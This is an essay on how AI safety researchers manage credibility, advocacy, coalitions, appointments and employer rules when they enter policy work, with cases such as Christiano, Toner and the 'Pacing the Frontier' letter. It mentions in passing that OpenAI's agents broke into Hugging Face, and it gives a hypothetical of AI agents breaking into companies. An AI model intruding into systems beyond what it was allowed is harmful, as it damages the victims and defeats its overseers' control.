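Researchers have tested whether scientists lose credibility when they take a public position. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a single post from his Facebook page. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of a finding to support for a particular policy. One of the researchers described the experiment in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation.

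Five of the six posts did no harm to Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he made an equally specific call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned against treating it as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions (quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017)). His caution seems right, since one Facebook post by a stranger is a weak test of what happens to a scientist who campaigns for years.

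*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who backed a controversial or an uncontroversial solution, on subjects including climate change, flu and marijuana. Taking a position raised credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. Kotcher co-wrote both studies, so this one is not an independent check on the first.

Endorsing a politician appears to be much riskier. The scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the economist Floyd Jiuyun Zhang later ran an experiment in which he told a randomly chosen subset of 4,260 people about the endorsement. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, he reports that the news reduced and polarised trust in Nature and in scientists. Trump supporters who heard about the endorsement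 rated the journal as less well informed and more biased, and became less willing to get information about COVID-19 from it. The endorsement did little to change participants' opinions of the candidates.

In 2024, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin re-examined Zhang's study in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They describe a large fall in Trump supporters' trust in Nature and a much smaller fall in their trust in American scientists. The effects were larger among people who had thought Nature unlikely to endorse a candidate, so surprise seems to have made the damage worse, as the onion test would predict.

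In another online experiment, 3,700 Americans rated invented profiles of academics with different politics and found the politically neutral ones most credible. The more strongly academics on the left or the right expressed their politics, the less credible they seemed, especially to people on the opposite side.

Whether scientists lose credibility therefore seems to depend mainly on which position they take and who is listening, and much less on whether they take one at all. The nuclear post is the best evidence for this, since Wilson also advocated a policy in the carbon dioxide post. Open partisanship looks like the kind of advocacy most dangerous to a scientist's credibility.

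None of these experiments was about AI. If the pattern holds for AI, a researcher who supports a duty to report AI incidents risks little, because people with different fears can agree with it. Supporting a ban on superintelligence would probably hurt her standing more with some audiences. The experiments predate the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, which may have led some listeners to treat a view about AI risk as a sign of party loyalty. They also measured average opinion among the public or journalists, whereas a scientist who wants a government job may need the approval of one minister.

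### Past statements and appointments

In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that housed the new US AI Safety Institute, were threatening to resign because they expected Paul Christiano to get a senior post there. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a related view that gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had supposedly made the choice herself, and one source complained that the hiring process was rushed and secretive.

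The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. It published before Raimondo, Christiano or the institute's director had replied to its requests for comment. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as assessing whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kaushik also sympathised with the staff, who had always relied on careful measurement and now had to help evaluate hypothetical risks.

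Raimondo appointed Christiano as head of AI safety the following month. The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, listed his doctorate, his work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback and the research centre he had founded. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security. The announcement left out his forecasts of catastrophe, but SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" in its headline and put his 50% prediction in its first paragraph.

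Some coverage also misstated Christiano's prediction. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* wrote of a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. Christiano's 50% had covered any irreversible damage to humanity's future, including damage short of extinction. Careful wording did not protect him, just as it had not protected Dario Amodei.

Christiano's p(doom) had little bearing on much of the job. A laboratory can test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. His beliefs could have mattered more when he chose which dangers to test for, or advised on how worrying a result was. A sceptic could reasonably ask for colleagues with other views to share those decisions. As far as anyone can tell from outside, his old statements led to some hostile headlines and perhaps lost him the goodwill of some colleagues, but did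 not lose him the post.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose Chris Fall as director instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

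Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported more bluntly that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign days after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, Burns lost the job because of a former employer's quarrel, and being more discreet about his opinions could not have prevented it.

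Officials can also face questions about their affiliations after they leave the job. In April 2026, more than a year after the Biden administration ended, the Washington Examiner raised questions about the outside ties of officials who had worked on AI in it. One of them, Ben Buchanan, replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to bring in AI experts.

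The center still lacked stable leadership after Burns was replaced. NDTV's *US AI safety agency head Chris Fall resigns after three months* reported that Fall had resigned and that the administration did not explain why. By November the center had another new name and still no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the center might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring it more money and attention.

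The center had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. In June, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop while the government carried out a new executive order. Withholding assessments is a more serious problem for a science arbiter than a director's old forecasts or former employer, because outside researchers can check an assessment for bias, whoever ran it, only if it is published.

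## Public criticism, message discipline and coalitions

Researchers correct one another's mistakes largely by criticising published work in public. Suppose a non-profit reports that AI agents broke into 400 companies last year, and a researcher finds that it counted many of them twice and the true number is 210. If she emails the non-profit, it may quietly fix its website. If she posts her finding, the journalists who repeated the figure can see it, the non-profit can defend its count, and readers can judge who is right. The next group to count break-ins will probably be more careful.

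Suppose the non-profit and the researcher's employer both belong to a coalition backing a law on reporting such break-ins, and a committee votes on it on Thursday. A lobbyist who opposes the bill forwards the researcher's post to every office. One wavering member has already used the figure of 400 in a speech and is embarrassed enough to vote no, although 210 would justify the law about as well. The non-profit stops showing the researcher its drafts, and the bill's sponsor stops inviting her employer to meetings.

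Message discipline is meant to prevent this, and much of it is harmless. If coalition members agree not to attack one another's reasons, the public loses little, since each member can still explain its own. Staying quiet about a false figure is worse because legislators will rely on that figure. Silence also puts the coalition at risk, since opponents who find the mistake first can accuse every member of hiding it.

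An organisation can also plan its message carefully without misleading anyone. A staff member at one group that explains AI risk to policymakers described holding many practice sessions with volunteers and rewriting whatever confused them. The group tries to state only what it believes and to include its uncertainties. Its staff don't open with experiments that weaken their case, but they will discuss them.

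### How coalitions form and break

A children's charity, a trade union and a group worried about extinction can all want AI companies to report incidents while having different harms in mind. Someone has to find a request that serves all three and draft a text, and each partner then strikes out whatever its own members would reject. The union objects to a sentence about productivity, and the charity doesn't want its donors to read about extinction. The final text is usually short. The partners also agree not to ridicule one another's reasons or make a separate deal with the other side.

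A shared text also lets people see who else agrees with them. When the US government was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter. They argued that officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

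Opponents can break up a coalition by giving one partner what it wants. In the summer of 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates and state officials from both parties opposed this moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and musicians, briefly accepted a five-year version that exempted laws on those subjects. Others in the coalition objected, she withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole measure. If she had kept to the deal, the rest of the coalition might well have lost.

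A coalition can also break up because it wins. The opponents of the moratorium had been united mainly by wanting to stop it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thinks their momentum disappeared because the technology industry's allies on the right gave up early.

Partners who disagree can also come to see compromise as betrayal. For example, some campaigners against fossil fuels fight carbon capture projects, even though climate groups generally support the technology. People who work in politics try to avoid this because they may need today's opponent as an ally next year. In 2024, several lobbyists at one firm represented both OpenAI and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which took opposite sides on California's SB 1047. Many lobbyists would consider this arrangement normal, though it might scandalize a researcher.

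### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner criticised OpenAI while serving on the non-profit board that controlled it. She had joined the board in 2021 and also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2023 she and her co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. CSET's summary recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if they break their word. For instance, a government that publicly promises to test its AI systems will look bad if it doesn't.

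One of the paper's three case studies covered companies that release language models. Toner and her co-authors noted that Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable. They thought this showed a willingness to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The example suits their argument, since Anthropic had given up a head start. But Toner was an OpenAI director, so she was also comparing her own company unfavorably with a rival.

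Altman met Toner to discuss the paper and reprimanded her in an email that the New York Times later saw. According to Futurism, he told her that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating a leak of users' data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner told the board she wished she had phrased some things better, but she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. Some executives replied that everything about OpenAI ended up in the press.

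Their accounts of what happened next conflict. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes Toner's claim that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. The New Yorker's source gave a similar account, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman disputed testimony that he was dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026).

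The board fired Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and Toner resigned. The paper probably didn't cause the firing. Toner said the directors were already seriously discussing dismissing Altman when the dispute over the paper began, and she testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. The next board hired a law firm, which concluded that no concern about AI safety had required his removal.

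Altman was right that people pay more attention to criticism from a director, because they assume she knows things that outsiders don't. But a paper about how AI companies signal their intentions could hardly leave out ChatGPT, the most important release of the period. If it had, readers who knew about Toner's board seat would have suspected her of protecting OpenAI. Leaving the case study to her co-authors would have been safest for OpenAI, but the paper would have lost the contribution of the author who sat on an AI company's board.

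Toner and Altman also seem to have disagreed about whom she served. A director normally looks after the company, but OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to put its mission of benefiting humanity first. During the crisis, an OpenAI lawyer warned Toner that firing Altman might ruin the company. According to Fortune (2023), she held that even that outcome could "align with the mission". A director who understands her duty that way won't consider a critical passage in a paper disloyal, but a chief executive dealing with regulators probably will.

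### OpenAI's staff and its political work

OpenAI's political work has since divided its leaders from some of its employees. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, had helped Airbnb fight local housing rules and set up a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) A magazine story about his aggressive methods stunned some OpenAI staff who had not known his history, according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

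In 2025, as part of its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a non-profit that had backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, recounts that OpenAI demanded documents about Calvin's communications with Musk, including any about AI safety laws that Encode supported. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. OpenAI replied that its legal team, not Lehane, handled such requests and that they were a routine step in litigation. A company can reasonably want to know whether the man suing it is also behind its critics. But a small non-profit that has to hand over its correspondence about a bill may hesitate to support the next one, whatever OpenAI intended.

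Political donations provide the best public evidence of a split between a company's leaders and its employees, because US law requires campaigns to disclose them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes politicians who want stricter state laws on AI. Inc. (2026) compared the nearly $76 million the PAC had raised with the much smaller sums OpenAI employees had given to the other side. Mission Local found that OpenAI employees and Anthropic employees had each given hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate who wrote SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047. OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed SB 1047. At Anthropic, Amodei and his staff donated to the same committees.

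Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, told Inc. that the donations showed how worried the people building AI were. Even after the subpoena, she suggested that OpenAI's employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly. But donors are an unusual group, so their choices can't show what most employees think. The agreement at Anthropic may exist only because people who dislike its politics apply for jobs elsewhere.

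Some employees have defended their colleagues in policy. According to the newsletter Obsolete, a well-known OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wrote that the super PAC Leading the Future and the company's global affairs team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". In May 2026 an OpenAI spokesman told the New York Times that the company and the super PAC were separate. They are legally separate, but *The Influence Machine* reports that Lehane helped to design the super PAC, so outsiders have some reason for doubt.

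### The case for arguing inside a company

Many safety researchers at AI companies argue with their colleagues in private and say little in public. One at Google DeepMind defended this approach in an online debate, arguing that most safety researchers have no public following, so their colleagues would hardly notice if they spoke out. In this researcher's view, a memo or a comment in a company-wide chat is more likely to reach the people who decide how to train the next model. The researcher also argued that if safety researchers cause trouble for the press office, senior executives may see all of them as radicals and stop listening.

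The same researcher thought that outsiders infer too much from a company's rules on interviews. A large company is a bureaucracy in which press officers try to avoid embarrassment and other people choose the safety methods. An employee who called the whole industry insane on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, but would be fired only for carrying on after being told to stop. The researcher admitted that cautious interviews may mislead listeners who assume that the speaker is being completely frank.

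One critic thought this downside was much too great. He argued that when listeners hear researchers talk cheerfully about their latest results, they conclude that the scientists have the danger under control. He wanted researchers who would prefer a worldwide halt to say so briefly in every interview. If a company silenced them for that, he thought they should leave, because their presence was making the company look safer than it was. Several elected officials had also told him they noticed that AI companies talk about risk but never ask the government to stop them.

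One person who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind moved from the researcher's side to the critic's. They came to think that most people inside a company watch what others are willing to say, so keeping quiet strengthens the taboo against speaking out. At one point at OpenAI, they had been afraid of angering people enough to get fired, even though they hardly cared about keeping the job.

Arguing internally makes most sense when the decision is the company's alone, such as a choice between two ways of training a model. It does little to help a legislator decide whether companies need outside supervision, and outsiders can't check whether it worked. It also fails when managers won't listen. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that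 may be failing to address these issues". The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. Others have resigned over limits on what they could publish.

The DeepMind researcher doubted that even 50 employees of AI companies would publicly ask the government to shut down all AI companies, including their own. That prediction has not been tested, but far more than 50 have since signed something milder.

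### Two joint statements

A short joint statement combines the habits of both professions. Researchers sign their own names to a public claim, as they would on a paper, but accept negotiated wording, as coalition members do. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, was designed to make an awkward subject easier to raise. According to the Center, it was also meant to create common knowledge among experts of how many of them took the risk of extinction seriously.

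The sentence included the word that was hardest to say, "extinction", but the organisers left out almost everything else that people might have argued about. It gave no probability, date or explanation of how AI might kill everyone, and it did not propose a policy. Scientists with very different estimates of the risk could therefore sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could sign without agreeing to do anything differently. Representative Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed.

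"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories, who work at AI companies, warn that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace.

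| | Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Pacing the Frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Human extinction | AI progress that nobody can understand or control |
| Request | Make the risk a global priority | US support for international work on tools to pace AI development |
| Left out | Any probability, date, cause or policy | The word "extinction", any slowdown now, what the tools would be and who would decide to use them |
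| Signatories | Scientists, executives and public figures | Employees of AI companies |

The organisers of the 2026 letter gave politicians something to do but didn't name the worst outcome, which was nearly the opposite of what the organisers of the 2023 statement had done. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter with commentary in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it attracted more signatures because it didn't fully describe the danger and used the word "pacing" where others had written "pause". He believed that any blunter wording would have put off important signatories. This is plausible, but nobody tested a blunter version.

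Signatories' personal comments on the letter's website show how much people who signed the same text disagreed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". That seems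 right for most of them, but Carroll's comment shows that it may not be true of everyone.

Nate Soares criticised the letter clause by clause. He thought the phrase "to realize AI's potential" treated AI as a good thing that needed a little extra care. He also suspected that "address emerging risks" would make readers think of the recent break-in, while many signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that this phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was justified.

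The letter might fail the onion test for a senator who read nothing else, because he could take it as a request about cybersecurity and be surprised to learn that some signatories fear extinction. The comments make this less likely, since anyone can look up what a particular person believes. A future joint letter could reduce the problem further by saying that its signatories disagree about how large the danger is. But careful wording can't always prevent misrepresentation. Some opponents attacked the letter as a demand to stop AI, much as campaigners had turned Amodei's hedged range into a one-in-four chance of extinction.

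The letter is also weaker evidence of staff dissent than it appears. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so employees were mostly agreeing with their bosses. Even so, a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved by akrolsmir (2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may dislike publicity, but others may have doubted that the company's endorsement would protect them. Jacob Coxon signed by name as an Anthropic employee weeks before he resigned.

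Using LinkedIn employee counts, one observer estimated that about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed the letter. The others didn't necessarily disagree with it, since many may never have seen it, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

Encode, the group whose lawyer OpenAI had subpoenaed, helped organise the letter. OpenAI might not have endorsed a text that Encode was promoting if either side had treated the subpoena as unforgivable. Companies can also cooperate on one letter and disagree on another. Simon Willison noted on his blog that an industry letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, came out shortly before "Pacing the Frontier" without Anthropic's signature.

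A coalition that asks for more usually loses some of these partners. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence soon had over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The signatories came from both left and right, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic endorsed the call.

### Humans First

A campaign that needs a leader and a shared way of speaking is harder to hold together than a list of signatures. In March 2026 dozens of people met in a New York church hall under the name Humans First to oppose how technology companies were imposing AI on Americans. Joe Allen, an associate of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, was one of the speakers for the right. One organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, had made his name in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the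 alliance lasted exactly a month.

Humans First then declared itself an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader, Amy Kremer, had come up through the Tea Party movement and helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She said a joint group had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right used different words and worked in completely different ways. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. Many people on the left want much the same thing, so the two sides may have agreed on policy but been unable to work in one organisation.

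Some of Trump's allies doubted that the group was really conservative. It had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, accused its backers of changing "the wrapper on a product" to sell regulation to the right. Others suspected astroturfing, in which a sponsor disguises its campaign as a grassroots movement. Critics had made a similar complaint in 2023 about the fellows Open Philanthropy funded in Congress.

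The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claimed that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years and hired Republican lobbyists as cover. That figure includes grants to non-profits as well as money for lobbying and political causes, so it is a poor measure of what they spent to influence AI policy.

Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had given the center nothing for several years, and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. She became involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped people take their own lives. She also accused critics of taking money from AI companies.

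Her answer covers only the group's current funding, and she did not deny its origins. Those origins alone don't make the group a front. Coalitions are supposed to bring together people with different motives, and a Trump supporter who fears for children can sincerely want the same law as a researcher who fears extinction. It would be more troubling if the center still chose the group's demands, or if supporters had joined without knowing who started it. The Examiner's report doesn't establish either. Most American non-profits don't have to name their donors publicly, so unless Humans First publishes a list, its supporters have to take Kremer's word for who funds it.

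## How people who work in both settings handle the conflicts

A researcher who takes a policy job can settle some of these conflicts before she starts by agreeing what she may publish, whom she speaks for and which decisions she will stay out of. Fellowship programmes give the most explicit advice on this, because their fellows often arrive straight from a laboratory.

### What fellowship programmes tell newcomers

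The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in government offices as fellows, usually for a year. AAAS's *Communication Policies, Platforms, Etc* requires fellows to "maintain a dispassionate tone" and look out for "both real and perceived conflicts of interest". They are to check with their host office's press staff before talking to a reporter, and to make clear in the interview that they speak as individuals. *STPF Essentials* (2025), the slides for AAAS's September 2025 orientation, also tells fellows to check their office's social media policy and to state "views represent my own" in their profiles. Fellows should treat even their own WhatsApp groups and Slack channel as public forums.

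The association also has a rule about credit. A fellow who drafted a bill can say "I helped write this bill" or "I was instrumental in writing this bill", but she should not say "I wrote this bill", because the legislator counts as its author. The legislator stays publicly responsible for the bill, and the fellow can still list her work on it on her CV.

The host office sets many of the other rules. AAAS (2026) asks the fellow's mentor there to explain at the start how far the fellow can represent the office. TechCongress, which sends technologists to Congress, requires its fellows to obey congressional ethics rules and the office's own (*How to host a fellow*). At Horizon, the programme that Politico investigated in 2023, fellows' work is "fully supervised and directed by their host organization" (Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026)).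 Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so they can ask each office about outside writing before choosing.

Formal rules like these mostly cover new statements, and newcomers rely on informal advice about old posts. Washington professionals who advised effective altruists on policy careers told them to keep a low profile online and to use a pseudonym if they wanted to blog. They suggested that people who hate censoring themselves could become advocates or journalists instead. They also warned that a harmless affiliation might become harmful later, which events in September 2026 confirmed.

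The advice to delete old posts protects a career but suits researchers poorly, because their old posts show what they predicted and whether they were right. Deleting a five-year-old estimate of the risk from AI may also fail, since someone may have kept a copy, and the deletion would then look worse than the estimate. Leaving the post up and adding a dated note about what has changed would usually be better.

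Fellows' accounts are mostly cheerful. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Anna Nickelson, a roboticist who began her fellowship in January 2025, calls working for a senator "by far, the weirdest job I've ever had" and says that she loved it. An engineer warned in IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for American engineers, that it feels strange when "the technical merits of your idea are insufficient for success". Another fellow said in the same magazine that the whole office worked to help the boss serve the state or district, but that electoral politics played "stunningly little" part in how the office developed policy.

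Research contacts can be useful in these jobs. Stanford's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy* describes a legislative fellow who, while working on the renewal of a 2015 cybersecurity law, called a professor who had helped draft the original. In Britain, a researcher who joined a government project on childhood in November 2025 told DSIT, the science ministry, that it was exciting to have "one foot in academia and one in government".

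Programmes seeking applicants published most of these accounts, so the accounts probably leave out the worst experiences. One former congressional staffer, speaking anonymously, called their worst colleagues cutthroat and narcissistic.

### Publication rights and recusal

A researcher joining a company or government institute can ask for publication terms in writing. She needs to know who will review her drafts, what they can object to, how long they have, and whether she may tell readers that something has been left out. She should also list the papers she has already started, because her co-authors never agreed to wait for her new employer's review. METR and Redwood Research negotiated similar terms before they investigated OpenAI's agents.

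Even good terms protect only the answers to the agreed questions, and METR's agreement with OpenAI ruled out some important questions. Rules can also become more burdensome as an employer grows more prominent, as Miles Brundage found at OpenAI. A short list of permitted objections and a deadline would protect a researcher better than a promise to be reasonable.

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a personal interest in it. A new official lists her past employers, funders and investments, and her supervisor gives the affected work to someone else. The Senate Ethics Manual, quoted in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, bars fellows from working on issues "related to the interest of the individual company or industry" that pays them. The senator must make sure the fellow follows this rule. Under the House manual, a fellow's duties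 should not benefit her sponsor, directly or indirectly, except by broadening her knowledge.

Enforcement is inconsistent. Senate offices have to register a fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and then file a form every quarter. Despite these rules, the watchdog group POGO found potential conflicts of interest when it reviewed 630 of the forms, most of them from 2016 to 2018, for *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. In a separate appeal for safeguards, POGO complained that the House kept no records on fellows and called for barring former fellows from lobbying their old office for a year.

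Recusal rules work best when the sponsor's interest is financial. A fellow sponsored by a drug company can avoid work on drug prices and still be useful. But an office takes a Horizon fellow because she knows about AI, and if her funder's interest is AI safety, strict recusal would leave her with almost nothing to do. If the rules cover only financial interests, they don't address the concerns of the critics in Politico's coverage, who worried about the funder's ideas.

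A sensible compromise would be to disclose the funding, let her work on AI bills in general, and keep her away from decisions about particular organisations. She should not help choose which research centre gets a federal grant if her funder supports one of the candidates. If she used to work at OpenAI and still owns shares, she should sell them or avoid bills that would affect the company. The Senate is already stricter with many committee employees, who must sell substantial holdings that their committee's actions could directly affect unless they get written permission (Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest*).

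### Speaking in a personal capacity

Rob Reich used a disclaimer in a talk about the US AI Safety Institute in March 2025, two months after he left it. When someone asked how Western institutes should deal with Chinese AI companies, he said he was giving "my own views here, not the official views of the Safety Institute". He then said that an international network of institutes built on democracy and human rights would probably leave China out, while one built on open science would let in any government that wanted to join. He wanted public bodies whose scientific work was protected from party politics and rivalry between countries.

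This was an easy case, since Reich had already left and was speaking to people who knew the subject. Someone still in the job should ask for any clearance she needs, leave out confidential information and repeat the disclaimer when she gets to the controversial part. She should also check whether the activity is allowed. Senate staff, for example, may not take on outside activities that create even the appearance of a conflict of interest, so a staffer could not run an AI campaign at weekends, even with a disclaimer.

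Disclaimers often fail with the public. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets staff name their employer on professional networking sites if they add a disclaimer, but warns that people may still complain about their posts. Staff can also break its social media policies by how they express an opinion. The problem is worse for senior people. Helen Toner wrote her paper in her university job, but Sam Altman still treated it as criticism from an OpenAI director. Even when a disclaimer makes clear who is responsible for a view, listeners will still assume that a senior person's view indicates something about the organisation.

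### Separate organisations and separate documents

Groups that want to do both research and campaigning can put them in separate organisations. American tax law encourages this, because it limits how much a charity can lobby and bars it from supporting candidates. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate lobbying arm. The separation means little unless the researchers control what they publish and the lobbyists cannot delay a result until after a vote.

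Outsiders can judge how separate a research group is from its advocacy partner by whether it has ever published something that hurt the partner's campaign. If it never has, they may reasonably treat the two as one organisation, particularly if the two share leaders or funders. Even a real separation may not convince opponents, as Humans First discovered. Running two organisations also costs more, which is hard on a group with five employees.

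A field can also divide the work among organizations. METR tests models, Horizon places experts, Control AI campaigns, and other groups draft bills. A legislator can then ask METR for evidence without asking it to endorse Control AI's demands. This works only while each group is honest about its job. An evaluator that secretly chose its tests to help a campaign would damage both its reputation and the campaign's.

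Individual officials can keep their recommendations and neutral analysis in separate documents, instead of dividing them between organisations. British civil servants routinely give ministers frank advice in private while the government publishes a more neutral account of the options. An official might write in a memo that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and recommends compulsory tests. The public paper could set out the costs of compulsory tests, voluntary tests and no tests, without her recommendation.

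The danger is that the two documents imply different things about the facts. Suppose the public paper said only that "experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe". That would be true, but anyone who later saw the memo would feel misled. The paper could say instead that "some experts, including some who advise this government, consider the risk serious". This reveals neither the official's name nor her advice, and nothing in the memo contradicts it.

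### Working inside, working outside and resigning

Reich also described how the inside game had changed the way people talked about AI risk. Around 2015, effective altruists spoke of existential risk, which did not interest officials much. Some people in AI safety then began to speak of catastrophic risk and to show national security officials how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. "And it worked," Reich said, though he made clear that he was describing the strategy, not endorsing it. The strategy also led officials to see AI safety mainly as a national security problem, a view that was hard to change later.

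Outsiders can make up for what insiders leave out by saying it themselves. If a campaign demands a ban on superintelligence, an insider who asks for a reporting requirement may also seem more moderate. But a senator who hears both could wonder whether the experts think reporting is enough. The insider can prevent this by saying she would like to go further but is asking for what might pass.

There may be too few outside critics, because the work is poorly rewarded. One policy advocate argued in an online discussion that anyone known for criticising AI companies gives up the chance to work at one, and that people in effective altruism had labelled some outspoken groups "unilateralist" and "not serious". Someone who runs a website rating the companies replied that senior safety researchers had been overwhelmingly positive about the site. The advocate thought it was better received because it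 didn't really threaten the companies' interests.

People can also divide the work by time. Reich thinks that governments change policy either in small steps or in a rush after a disaster, and that far too few people in AI safety are preparing drastic proposals for the second case. The Hugging Face break-in gives his argument some support. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act followed OpenAI's disclosure within days, and anyone with a draft ready that week had a much better chance of being heard. Reich added that wishing for a catastrophe would be perverse.

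Resigning is the most drastic way to escape an employer's rules. It worked for Jacob Coxon, whose warning reached a mass audience, but a person can resign in protest from the same job only once. People who resign still have a duty of confidentiality, and in a fast-moving field their inside knowledge will soon be out of date. They should therefore work out from their contracts exactly what they can say before they resign.

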